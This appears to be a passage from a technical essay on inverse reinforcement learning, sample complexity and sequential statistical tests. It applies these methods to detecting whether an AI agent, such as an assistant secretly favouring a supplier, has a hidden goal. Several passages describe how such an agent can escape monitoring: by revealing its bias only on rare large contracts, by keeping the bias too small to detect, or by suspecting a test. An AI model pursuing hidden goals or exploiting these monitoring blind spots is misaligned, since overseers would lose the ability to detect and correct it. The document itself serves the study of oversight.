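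It also matters whether the agent is rewarded for its actions or for their outcomes. Cao and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell that if shaping depends on the state the agent actually reaches, it has no effect on optimal behaviour in any environment with the same discount factor. The same is true for soft-optimal agents.

Suppose that moves in the example start to fail half the time, while the discount factor stays at 0.9. If the agent receives the shaped reward's −9.22 and 8.39 for trying to leave, it will leave A with probability 0.64 and B with probability 0.36, so an observer can detect the shaping. But if the extra reward is 10 for each step that starts in B and −9 for each step that ends there, the agent will still leave A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The shaped reward can then be told apart from the plain one only by changing the discount factor,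 not by changing what the actions do.

### What remains hidden, and what an observer can still predict

Rolland and colleagues also prove that if part of the state changes independently of the agent and everything else in the environment, then no number of observed agents, in any number of such environments, can identify the reward. The weather and the stock market are typical examples of such a part.

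An agent might have a preference about a part of the state that it cannot affect. For example, an assistant might want the supplier's share price to be high but have no way to move it. Its actions make no difference to the reward it gets from the price, so it acts exactly like an assistant that ignores the price. Making the market more or less volatile would not reveal the difference, but giving the assistant some influence over the price might, such as the job of writing the supplier's press releases.

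An observer can often predict what an agent will do even when they can't identify its reward. Rolland and colleagues give the exact condition in Theorem 11. If the observer would learn nothing more about the reward from a new environment, then every reward that fits so far correctly predicts the agent's behaviour there. Otherwise, at least one of those rewards makes a wrong prediction. The observer can check the condition before the agent enters the new environment, again by computing ranks.

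In an experiment on a grid where wind pushes the agent around, observing four agents, each under a different mix of wind directions, was enough to predict behaviour under any other mix, though the reward remained unidentifiable. In a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates independently of its decisions, observing behaviour under two low levels of volatility was enough to predict behaviour at 15 times the higher level.

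Assuming a particular form for the reward can make it identifiable when adding environments cannot. The model of the firm has 400 states, and its matrix has rank 552, below the 799 required to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues then assume that the reward is a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, remaining capital and new investment. This lets them recover the weights exactly.

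Observers of AI agents need an assumption of this kind for another reason. The theorems require the same states and actions in both environments, but two coding projects rarely share even one state. An observer can combine evidence from both only by describing the goal in terms that apply to each, such as the supplier's income and the quality of the code. The observer must also assume that the goal stays the same, although the instructions in a new project may well change it.

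Other people and programs are part of an agent's environment too. Suppose a poacher hunts in either the east or the west of a reserve, and a ranger spends half of the time in each. The east is worth 10 to the poacher when the ranger is away and −8 when the ranger is there. The west is worth 2 when the ranger is away and 0 when the ranger is there. Both average 1, so the poacher goes to each equally often. A second poacher, for whom both sides are worth 1 wherever the ranger is, would do the same. If the ranger moves to the east for good, the first poacher will switch to the west, while the second will keep going to each equally often.

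Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study games in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. They prove that in some of these games, watching the responses to one fixed strategy is not enough, even with unlimited data. No method can then guarantee a better than even chance that the first player's loss from misjudging the other's goals will fall below a certain amount. They recommend choosing strategies to provoke informative responses. An auditor who always checks an AI agent the same way faces much the same problem as the ranger with the fixed patrol.

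### When the agent's rationality is unknown

These results all assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its goal into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes an agent by a reward function R and a *planner* p, a procedure that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skills, biases and confusions. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

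"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help, because a planner can also ignore the reward and produce the agent's behaviour in all of them.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. By this measure, several absurd explanations are very simple, because each needs a program barely longer than one for the policy itself. One is that the agent wants nothing and follows the policy by rote. Another is that all it wants at each moment is to do what the policy prescribes. A third is that it hates doing what the policy prescribes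 and always does what it hates most.

Even a sensible explanation of an agent's behavior has a rival that is about as simple. The rival reverses the sign of every reward and uses a planner that reverses the signs back before it plans, so the policy is the same but the goal is the opposite. An assistant that keeps recommending a supplier could be competently trying to help the supplier, or trying to hurt it and getting every decision wrong. Both explanations predict the same recommendations in every environment.

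A preference for simplicity may still favour the friend. If each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's prior probability, and the two reversals add ten bits, the enemy starts out about a thousand times less likely. But those odds depend on the choice of programming language, and observing the agent can't change them, because both explanations fit everything it does equally well.

Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that any explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones. This is the weaker part of their argument, and they present it as a conjecture. They argue that human biases take a lot of information to describe, that people disagree about what is rational, and that centuries of effort have produced no simple recipe for separating goals from errors. But a complicated explanation can still be the shortest one. If something like goals and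 planning does produce a person's behaviour, the shortest program for that behaviour may contain both, and the rote explanation would be slightly longer. The same reasoning would also count against physics, where one could replace the laws of nature with a single law that whatever happened had to happen.

Telling opposite goals apart matters less to an observer who only wants to predict what an AI agent will do. An agent that wants to hurt the supplier but always ends up helping it skews the recommendations just as much as one that wants to help. The difference would matter if a more capable version of the model stopped making the mistakes that lead the hostile agent to help the supplier. It also matters to anyone who wants to help an agent get what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this case and show that a helper who knows nothing about the planner can't rule out a loss at least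 half as large as the worst possible one.

Their solution is to add what they call normative assumptions, which behaviour alone cannot supply. People must already share some of these, because they often agree about what someone else wants and where that person is going wrong. Even the weak assumption that the agent gets what it wants more often than it would by acting at random rules out the enemy, though not the friend. It doesn't rule out an agent that simply wants to follow its policy, so the observer still needs to assume something about what goals look like.

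### How wrong the model of the agent can be

Some researchers try to infer an agent's biases together with its goal. If someone pays for a gym and never goes, standard IRL infers that they enjoy paying for it. Owain Evans and colleagues allow for people who give too much weight to the immediate future, which makes it possible to infer that this person wants to be fit but keeps putting off exercise. This works because the researchers decided in advance which biases to allow. Rohin Shah and colleagues instead tried to learn the planner from data and ran into serious practical difficulties.

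Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review this work and conclude that no model of human decision-making will ever be exactly right. The practical question is whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward or a very wrong one. They derive exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from each of three standard models before the inferred reward becomes misleading. The experiments they review have mixed results. Chan and colleagues found that wrong models could cause large errors in the reward, but that the errors shrank as the models improved. Freedman and colleagues found that a mistake about which options the agent had could be catastrophic. For example, an observer might conclude that an assistant dislikes a cheap new supplier when the assistant has never heard of it.

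In the two-state example, errors can be small or large. Suppose the agent has the shaped reward, and the observer thinks that the lower discount factor is 0.5 when it is really 0.6. The observer will infer a reward of 5.89 for leaving B instead of 8.39, and −6.97 for leaving A instead of −9.22. The agent's goal is still recognisable from these incorrect values.

Now suppose the agent doesn't believe the warning that the task may end early, so it keeps acting as if the discount factor were 0.9. It leaves A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2 in both environments. The environments pass the rank test and the plain reward fits the data perfectly, so the observer concludes that the agent must have the plain reward. More episodes would only make the observer more confident. Re-running an AI agent in altered settings carries the same risk if the agent misses the change or suspects a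 test.

### Whether an agent has a goal at all

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no one can objectively measure whether an agent is pursuing a goal. They mainly criticise a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, which counts an agent as directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is optimising for that goal. By this definition, a mouse that heads straight for the cheese is strongly directed towards cheese, and one that wanders at random is not.

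They object that a goal can always be described in more detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese or any food, or it may want to stop another mouse from eating the cheese. They also object that the measurement depends on how the observer sets up the problem. In a maze without cheese, every route is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so its behaviour is no different from wandering. A third objection is that the calculation becomes intractable when two mice try to anticipate each other.

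They doubt that looking inside the agent would help, because different internal mechanisms can serve the same goal. To demonstrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

The theorems on identifiability suggest that the argument about detail is only partly right. Whether a mouse wants any cheese or only mozzarella depends on what it would do if someone offered it cheddar, not on who is watching. If no available environment could separate two descriptions of the mouse's goal, both predict the same behaviour in all of those environments. The observer does choose which goals and environments to consider. After that, given a model of how the agent makes decisions, whether its behaviour identifies the goal is a mathematical question.

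The other objections are weaker. Bergerault and colleagues do infer goals in a two-player game, though it is a simple one in which the second player responds to a known strategy. The experiment with small networks mainly shows that raw weights are hard to read. Rearranging the units in a network's hidden layers changes the order of its weights but not its behavior, and that alone could make a classifier fail. An observer could probably have identified the task each network had learned just by giving it examples from both tasks.

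Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful as long as researchers state their assumptions. They would rather observe how agents' behaviour changes across conditions in realistic simulations, without attributing goals to the agents. Such simulations would provide the varied evidence needed to identify a goal. But without some hypothesis about what the agent is trying to do, an observer has little basis for predicting its behaviour in conditions that nobody has simulated.

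## How many episodes are needed

Unlimited data from an environment may be enough to identify an agent's goal, but observers have only a finite number of episodes. How many they need depends mainly on how often situations that reveal the goal occur and on who chooses the tasks.

### Seeing every state at least once

An observer can't learn how an agent behaves in a state that never comes up. If a state occurs in a share p of episodes, and the episodes are independent, the chance that N episodes all miss it is

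(1 − p)^N

If a state occurs in 1% of episodes, it takes 299 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. As a rule of thumb, a state that occurs in a fraction p of episodes requires about 3/p episodes.

Suppose an environment has 100 states, and the rarest occur in 1% of episodes. After N episodes, the chance of having missed at least one state is no greater than the sum of the chances of missing each, which is at most 100 × 0.99^N. About 760 episodes bring this sum below 5%. With 200 states, the observer needs only about 70 more episodes. But if the rarest states occur half as often, the observer needs about twice the original 760.

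The assistant in the earlier example favours its supplier only on very large contracts. If one task in 10,000 involves such a contract, an observer needs to watch about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

If the agent's choices vary, the observer also needs to see the same state many times. Estimating the probability that the agent takes a given action there to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 385 visits to the state if that probability is near one half. If the state comes up once in every hundred episodes, that means about 38,500 episodes.

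### Finding one reward that fits

Researchers have proved upper and lower bounds on how much data IRL needs. An *upper bound* is an amount of data with which some method is guaranteed to succeed. A *lower bound* is an amount below which every method fails in at least some cases. The published bounds count different things and have different targets, so they are hard to compare.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set the easiest target, finding a single reward function that makes the agent's policy optimal. They assume that the agent is a perfect optimiser, that its reward depends only on the state, and that the observer already knows its policy. The observer doesn't know the rules of the environment and estimates them from samples of what follows each action, so it learns more about the environment from more data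 but nothing new about the agent.

Ng and Russell's condition for a policy to be optimal gives one inequality for each state and alternative action. Errors in the estimated rules shift these inequalities, so a reward that fits the estimated environment may not fit the real one. To allow for this, Komanduru and Honorio require a margin β. Some reward, with absolute values that add up to 1, must make the agent's action better than every alternative by at least β. This also excludes the constant reward. With n states and k actions, the number of samples that suffices is then of order

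n² log(nk) / β²

Halving the margin quadruples the number of samples needed. With no margin, even a tiny error can make the true reward look wrong, so no finite number of samples is guaranteed to be enough.

*A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) shows that with fewer than about n log n observed steps, where n is the number of states, every method of inferring rewards is wrong at least half the time on a certain set of problems. These problems need different rewards but produce nearly identical data. In all of them, the agent always prefers an action that sends it to a random state. The alternative action leads to each state with slightly different odds in each problem. The proof uses Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, which limits how often anyone can guess the right problem from such similar data.

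The constants in this bound are small, so for 100 states it comes to only about 47 steps, fewer than the number of states. The two bounds are also very far apart. In one case that Komanduru and Honorio simulated, with seven states, seven actions and a margin of 0.0032, a version of the lower bound that accounts for the margin gives about 370 steps, while the 2019 formula, at 95% confidence and with all next states equally likely, gives more than a billion samples. Five methods succeeded less than half the time near the lower bound and improved only well above it.

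### Finding every reward that fits

Many rewards fit the same policy, so Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli try to estimate the whole set of rewards consistent with the agent's behaviour (*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). They call an estimate accurate to within ε if every reward in the true set differs from some reward in the estimated set by at most ε everywhere, and vice versa.

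They count queries to a simulator instead of episodes. In each query, the observer names a state, an action and a step of the task, and learns what happens next and what the agent would have done. This gives the observer much more control than watching episodes, in which the agent's choices determine which states the observer sees.

For tasks of H steps with S states and A actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and a probability δ of failure, they prove that any method needs at least this order of queries in the worst case:

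(H³SA / ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

Sampling every combination of state, action and step equally often achieves this lower bound, apart from logarithmic factors. The second bracket contains S because each action can lead to any of S states, and some rewards in the set put a high value on states that rarely follow, so the observer must estimate the probability of every next state well. With 100 states, 5 actions, 20 steps, an accuracy of 0.1 and 99% confidence, the lower bound is about 8.7 million queries.

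This main result again takes the agent's policy as known, so the queries go towards learning the environment. Developers who test an AI agent in an environment they built may already know its rules and not need these queries. They then need to learn only the policy, which is much easier if the agent is a perfect optimiser. Metelli and colleagues point out that they need to know only which actions such an agent ever takes in each state, since it takes only actions that are tied for best. If the agent also makes the same choice every time it reaches a state, one visit to each state reveals the whole policy. The 760 episodes in the coverage example would then very probably reveal everything this environment can reveal about the agent's goal.

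Assumptions that help to identify a goal can also make the inferred goal much more sensitive to small errors. Suppose an agent always chooses an action that leads to state X with probability 50.1% and to state Y otherwise, over another action that leads to each half the time. If the agent is a perfect optimiser that cares only about states, it must value X at least as much as Y. But an observer who estimates the probability as 49.9% will conclude the opposite. Telling 50.1% from 50% with 95% confidence takes nearly a million observations of the action. If the agent might also value the action itself, a small error in the estimated probability only slightly changes the set of possible rewards. Metelli and colleagues find the same sensitivity when they require the reward to be the same at every step of a task.

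### Bounds counted in episodes

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, do count episodes. They also estimate all the rewards that fit a perfect optimiser, but they use a more practical measure of error. They compare the total reward that a policy chosen by the observer would earn under the true and estimated reward functions, averaged over only the states that the policy visits.

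The table leaves out constants, logarithms and terms that matter less at high accuracy.

| Data | Episodes that suffice | Episodes needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Another policy's episodes, with the agent's choice noted in each state | H⁴S²C / ε² | H²SC × min(S, A) / ε² |
| The agent's own episodes | H³S² / ε² | No separate bound |
| Episodes in which the observer chooses the actions and learns what the agent would have done | H⁴S²A / ε² | H³SA × min(S, A) / ε² |

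C measures how well the data cover the policy the observer wants to know about. It is the average, over all situations, of the ratio between how often the policy encounters a situation and how often that situation appears in the data. If large contracts come up in half of the policy's episodes but in only 0.5% of the episodes in the data, their ratio is 100. If the data include no large contracts, C is infinite and no number of episodes is enough.

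C does not appear in the second row because the policy of interest is the agent's own, which the agent's episodes cover as well as any data could. But the guarantee is narrower, because the observer learns how much the agent's usual behaviour is worth to the agent under each possible goal, but not what the agent would gain from situations it never enters.

Zhao and colleagues deliberately underestimate rewards where data are scarce. This makes sense for a robot that will act on the inferred reward, because it discourages the robot from taking actions it has little data about. But it can mislead someone investigating an agent's goals, since a rare action may get a low inferred reward only because there were few examples of it.

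Rare actions are also a problem when the observer sees only which action the agent takes on each visit. The general bounds then require every action the agent ever takes in a state to have at least some minimum probability there, and the number of episodes includes a term that grows as this minimum shrinks. If an agent helps its supplier on one visit in a million, that rare action may be the only sign of its goal.

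The answer to the question in their title is roughly no, because with data collected in advance, IRL needs about as many episodes as ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from a factor that can be as large as the number of states. The exact number is much less certain. With 100 states, 5 actions and 20 steps, the two bounds in the first row differ by a factor of 8,000 and those in the third row by a factor of 400, ignoring constants. The theorem behind the third row's upper bound also applies only when ε is below about 10⁻²⁸ in this case. That bound shows how the number of episodes needed grows, but it can't be used to decide how many to run.

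### How fast the error shrinks for a soft-optimal agent

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study soft-optimal agents and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. For a coding assistant, the features might be code quality, the cost to the user and the supplier's income. The observer knows the environment and has to infer the weights from n complete episodes.

The squared error in the weights provably falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of episodes, so halving the error takes four times as many episodes. If the environment has no randomness and the model of the agent is right, the squared error is about λd/n, where λ is the agent's randomness. If no set of weights fits the agent exactly, the estimate approaches the best-fitting weights at the same rate.

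A nearly matching lower bound shows that better analysis can't do much to replace extra episodes. Even if the observer knows that the true weights lie in a tiny region, once n is large, any method has in the worst case at least a 50% chance of a squared error on the order of λd/n. The bounds match only up to logarithmic factors and only for environments without randomness. For random environments, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any practical method can reach the best possible rate.

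Earlier guarantees for recovering the weights required the data to cover every state. This one doesn't, largely because an error in the weights counts only to the extent that it would change the probabilities of the agent's trajectories. For example, the assistant cannot affect the supplier's share price, so an observer could be wrong by any amount about its weight and the measured error would still be zero. The main theorem assumes that no such features exist, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that the analysis can be extended to cases where they do, by treating rewards as equivalent if they produce the same trajectories.

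Features that rarely affect behaviour are a more practical concern. Suppose the measure gives a weight of 1 to errors about code quality, but only 0.0001 to errors about large contracts because large contracts rarely come up. With λ = 1 and 10,000 episodes, the typical error is about 0.01 for the weight on code quality and about 1 for the weight on large contracts. Both add the same amount to the measured error, although the one for large contracts is a hundred times larger.

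This error measure is sensible for predicting what the agent will do in the same environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, near the true weights, the measured error is within constant factors of a standard measure of the difference between the predicted and actual trajectories. But a small measured error doesn't guarantee accurate predictions in a new environment where large contracts are common.

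When a method picks one reward from all those that fit, more data makes the estimate more precise but no more likely to be the agent's own reward. Belomestny and colleagues use such a method to estimate the least-squares reward from one continuing trajectory. Lazzati and Metelli use another in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), where they estimate the average of the rewards that fit.

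The choice of environment can matter much more than the number of episodes. In the two-state example with a discount factor of 0.89, an observer needs about 6,600 decisions to tell the plain reward from the shaped one with at most a 5% chance of error either way. With a discount factor of 0.5, the observer needs only four.

### A constant goal and changing tasks

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that does a series of tasks while keeping the same underlying preferences. In each task, it maximises the sum of two rewards:

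total reward = θ + R

The observer knows R, the reward for the task, and wants to learn θ, the agent's intrinsic reward, which stays the same from task to task. In the paper, the agent is a person, and the observer is a machine that will act on the person's behalf. For example, a driver parking a car wants to finish parking but also cares about not boxing in the neighbours.

The same structure fits an AI assistant with a hidden goal, where R is its assigned work and θ is whatever else it wants. The analogy is imperfect because a person who wants help has reason to show their preferences, whereas an agent with a hidden goal has reason to conceal it.

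The agent is a perfect optimiser, and θ depends only on the state, with values between −1 and 1. The known task reward gives θ a scale, which ordinary IRL lacks when the agent is a perfect optimiser. If an assistant gives up 0.3 units of task reward to keep a supplier, the supplier is worth at least 0.3 to it. Only the zero point is still undetermined, and Amin and colleagues fix it by setting θ to zero in one reference state.

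### When the observer chooses the tasks

If the observer can choose any tasks, a binary search finds θ quickly. For example, each project might start with one of ten suppliers, which the assistant can permanently keep or remove. Having no supplier is the reference state, worth zero. The assistant keeps a supplier if θ + R for that supplier is above zero and removes it if the sum is below zero. The observer varies R to find the value at which the assistant switches between removing and keeping the supplier.

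The table shows the observer's search for a supplier's value to the assistant. The true value is 0.3, but at the start the observer knows only that it is between −1 and 1.

| Task | Task reward for keeping the supplier | What the assistant does | Values still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Keeps it | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | Removes it | 0 to 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.25 | Keeps it | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.375 | Removes it | 0.25 to 0.375 |

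The midpoint of the final range is 0.3125, close to the true value. Each task halves the range, so after t tasks the midpoint is off by at most 1/2^t. Getting the error down to ε therefore takes on the order of log(1/ε) tasks. Four tasks are enough for ε = 0.1, since 1/16 is less than 0.1.

The number of tasks doesn't depend on the number of suppliers, because the observer can set a different R for each supplier in the same task and run all ten searches at once. But a task, as Amin and colleagues use the term, is more than one episode, because after each task the observer learns how the agent behaves from every starting state. If each episode starts with only one supplier, the four tasks take 40 episodes.

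Inferring a real assistant's goals would probably take more episodes. A soft-optimal assistant chooses almost at random when the sum is close to zero, and most episodes in a binary search fall there. The observer would have to repeat those episodes and use the majority choice. The assistant might also recognise a series of projects with oddly precise penalties as a test.

### When the observer takes the tasks as they come

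An observer who monitors an AI system in use usually can't choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues model this by allowing any sequence of tasks, including the one least helpful to the observer. Before each task, the observer predicts what the agent will do. A prediction counts as a mistake if the agent's own total reward from following it would be more than ε below what its best policy would earn. The observer then sees what the agent would have done.

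The observer may be unable to identify the goal θ if nature sets the same task every day. It learns nothing more about θ after the first day, but it can predict the agent perfectly by copying what the agent did before. Amin and colleagues therefore bound the number of mistakes instead of the time it takes to find θ.

Suppose θ has d unknown values, each initially known only to lie between −1 and 1. The possible θ then form a d-dimensional cube. The observer encloses this cube in an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) and predicts that the agent will act as if θ were the ellipsoid's centre, c.

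Suppose this prediction is a mistake. Let x be the average time the predicted policy spends in each state, giving less weight to later steps, and let x* be the same for what the agent really did. The agent's behaviour earns more than ε above the prediction under its true goal, so

(θ + R) · (x* − x) > ε

The observer chose x because it was the best policy for a goal of c, so

(c + R) · (x* − x) ≤ 0

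Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives

(θ − c) · (x* − x) > ε

The task reward has cancelled out. The true θ must lie on one side of a flat surface through the centre of the ellipsoid, and the observer can discard everything on the other side. They then draw the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half and use its centre for the next prediction.

The new ellipsoid is larger than the half it encloses, so the volume falls by less than half. Each mistake multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))), which is a reduction of at least 4.4% in ten dimensions. The shrinking must eventually stop, because the cuts never remove points very close to the true θ. A point that differs from the true θ by less than ε/2 in every state would have passed the same test.

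The limit on mistakes comes from comparing the starting volume with the smallest possible final volume. The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d, which just contains the cube. The last must contain at least a ball of radius ε/4. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε)

which is of order d² log(d/ε). For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the volume can shrink by a factor of about 10²¹ in total, and at 4.4% per mistake that allows about 1,065 mistakes.

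Amin and colleagues also prove that any method the observer uses makes at least order d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case. In their proof, nature tests one state at a time and sets the task reward in the middle of the range still possible, so the observer can only guess and is wrong about half the time. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this argument guarantees only about five mistakes, so the worst case could be anywhere between about five and 1,065.

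### Why four tasks and 1,065 mistakes are not comparable

An observer who chooses the tasks needs four in total to learn every value of θ to within 0.1. When nature chooses the tasks, the observer can make at most 1,065 mistakes over an unlimited series, which might include millions of correct predictions. The observer may make only a few mistakes and may never learn θ, however long the series.

The limit also doesn't determine when the mistakes will happen. The assistant that favours its supplier only on very large contracts could behave as predicted for a million ordinary tasks. The observer would then mispredict what it does on the first very large contract, and that mistake would be the first evidence of the hidden goal. A long run of correct predictions may therefore mean that the observer understands the agent, or only that the tasks have been too similar.

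Amin and colleagues prove that if no possible task could cause another mistake, the observer's estimate of θ is accurate to within ε. An observer who cannot choose the tasks cannot check whether this condition holds. Each mistake is useful because it rules out some of the remaining goals. In the proof of the lower bound, nature makes the observer fail by setting the same kind of task that an observer in control would choose.

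Amin and colleagues show that an observer who can change what an agent is rewarded for, but not its tools or surroundings, can identify θ using on the order of d² log(d/ε) well-chosen task rewards, provided the agent has enough control over its environment. They measure this control by how much the agent's policies differ in the time they spend in each state. If no policy can change how much time the agent spends in some state, changing the task reward won't reveal how much it values that state. The observer therefore can't learn how much the agent values the supplier's share price in this setting either.

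### When the observer sees only single trajectories

These limits assume that the observer sees the agent's average behaviour in a task, but a single episode shows only one way the task could have gone. Amin and colleagues adapt the method to single trajectories. An expert who knows the goal checks each of the learner's actions. When an action is clearly worse than the best available, the expert demonstrates what to do from that state onwards, because a demonstration from the start of the task might never reach that state.

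One demonstration is too noisy to justify discarding half of the remaining goals, so the learner averages a batch of demonstrations. The error in an average of m demonstrations shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so the batch must contain on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations to bring the error below a fixed fraction of ε. The number of mistakes grows by about the same factor, to order d²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. With ε = 0.1, it rises about a hundredfold, from around a thousand to the order of a hundred thousand.

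Using this method on an AI assistant with a hidden goal raises two further difficulties. First, the observer would not have the expert's judgements. They could see that the assistant had done something unexpected, but not how much worse the expected action would have been for its goal. Second, they would need to know the task reward R as the assistant itself values it. The observer can infer only the sum θ + R from behaviour, so any error in R becomes an equal and opposite error in θ. If training has taught the assistant to value widely used software at 0.2 more than the observer assumes, the observer will infer a hidden preference of 0.2 for whichever supplier is popular, and more episodes will make that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

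## Calculating when a hidden goal shows across deployments

Someone monitoring a fleet of AI agents can ask whether the records look more like the work of an honest agent or of one with a hidden goal, without first working out what the agents want. This is a test between two hypotheses, and statisticians have known since the 1940s how to calculate roughly how many observations such a test takes.

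### How evidence adds up

Suppose an assistant chooses between two email suppliers for tasks that both suit equally well. An honest assistant picks each supplier half the time, while one that secretly favours the first picks it 60% of the time.

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of what the monitor saw if the assistant is biased, divided by its probability if the assistant is honest. The ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 each time the assistant picks the favoured supplier and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 each time it picks the rival. If the episodes are independent, the monitor multiplies these ratios together, then multiplies the result by the odds they gave to bias beforehand.

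A single episode can therefore move even odds to at most 1.2 to 1. Ten episodes with six picks of the favoured supplier move them to 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴, or about 1.22 to 1. A hundred episodes with sixty such picks move them to about 7.5 to 1.

Multiplying ratios is the same as adding their logarithms, so the average logarithm per episode measures how fast the evidence grows. This average is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*. If P(x) is the probability of behaviour x from the biased agent, and Q(x) its probability from the honest one, then

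D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

In the example, D is 0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8, or about 0.0201. Odds of 1,000 to 1 have a logarithm of 6.91, so a monitor who starts from even odds needs about 6.91/0.0201, or 343 episodes. This is only an average. After 343 episodes from the biased assistant, the odds could easily be anywhere between 25 to 1 and 40,000 to 1 by chance.

The table applies the same calculation to other illustrative cases.

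| Honest agent | Agent with a hidden goal | Average evidence per episode | Episodes for odds of 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the supplier 5% of the time | 15% | 0.070 | 98 |
| Picks the supplier 50% of the time | 60% | 0.020 | 343 |
| Does something overtly wrong once in a million episodes | Once in 10,000 | 0.00036 | 19,000 |
| Picks the supplier 50% of the time | 51% | 0.00020 | 34,500 |
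| Any behaviour | The same behaviour | 0 | No number is enough |

For small biases, the evidence per episode is proportional to the square of the bias, so a bias one tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many episodes to detect. A bias of ten percentage points is easier to detect when an honest assistant would rarely pick the supplier.

The overt act occurs in only one episode in 10,000, but on average it provides nearly twice as much evidence per episode as the one-point bias. By the coverage formula, it has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 30,000 episodes. If an honest agent would never do it, one sighting proves that the agent has a hidden goal. If honest agents also do it by mistake once in a million episodes, a sighting multiplies the odds of a hidden goal by 100, and the monitor will probably want to see it twice. A slight bias adds a tiny amount of evidence in every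 episode, so no single transcript reveals much.

The behaviour x can be a whole trajectory, not just a choice of supplier. Reducing each transcript to the supplier's name can lose evidence but never add any. If the biased assistant also misquotes the rival's prices, a monitor might learn more from a few full transcripts than from hundreds of supplier names.

### When to stop watching

People who monitor a running system see episodes one at a time and want to stop as soon as they know enough. Doing this with an ordinary significance test is risky, because repeating the test every day will eventually produce a significant result by chance, even if the agent is honest.

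Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, solved this problem with the *sequential probability ratio test*. The monitor updates the likelihood ratio after each episode. They conclude that the agent is biased if the ratio reaches an upper limit, such as 1,000, or honest if it falls to a lower limit, such as 1/1,000. Until then, they keep watching. If the agent is honest, the chance that the ratio reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the monitor watches.

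With these limits, the test takes around 340 episodes on average to tell 60% from 50%, whichever is true. A monitor who fixed the number of episodes in advance would need about 940 for the same error rates. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average.

The result depends on testing the right two hypotheses. Suppose the monitor tests 60% against 50%, but the assistant actually picks the supplier 51% of the time. Each episode then lowers the logarithm of the ratio by 0.016 on average, and the monitor will almost certainly conclude that the assistant is honest. It will reach the same wrong conclusion for any bias that leaves the share below about 55%.

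A monitor who doesn't know the size of the bias can calculate the ratio for several sizes and average the results. With ten candidate sizes, the average is at least a tenth of the ratio for the correct size. Making up for a factor of ten raises the number of episodes needed from 343 to about 457. Wald's limit on false alarms still holds.

A hidden goal might also appear partway through, for instance when a developer updates the model. A sequential test that has already cleared the agent will have stopped by then. Continuing to update the ratio would reveal the change too slowly, because after 10,000 honest episodes it would take about 10,000 biased ones just to bring the odds back to even. Statisticians instead use a *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which adds up the same logarithms but resets to zero whenever the total becomes negative, so earlier honest episodes don't offset later evidence of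 bias.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for using methods of this kind on deployed language models. A monitor scores each interaction for some property, such as safety, and raises an alarm when a statistic based on the scores crosses a threshold. Xie notes that behaviour can also shift because users send different prompts or the sources and tools the model relies on change. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but only weak evidence of a hidden goal.

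### Detecting a goal without identifying it

A monitor can detect a hidden goal by showing that an honest agent would not behave the way the observed agent does. Identifying the goal also requires ruling out every other goal that could explain the behaviour, and the alternative most similar to the true goal determines how long that takes.

Suppose one hidden goal would lead the assistant to pick the supplier 60% of the time and another would lead it to do so 61% of the time. A few hundred episodes are easily enough to distinguish either goal from honesty. If the assistant has the first goal, distinguishing it from the second takes about 33,000 episodes. If both goals lead to exactly 60%, the monitor can detect that something is wrong but can never determine which goal is responsible.

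*Identifying Intelligent Processes via Online Sequential Testing* (2026) studies a related problem, in which an evaluator has to work out which of several known language models is behind an interface, choosing each prompt based on the earlier answers. The paper notes that the standard theory takes the available prompts and test environments as given, whereas a real evaluator first has to decide which ones are worth building. For hidden goals, this may be the more important decision, since a handful of episodes in a well-chosen environment can replace thousands of ordinary ones.

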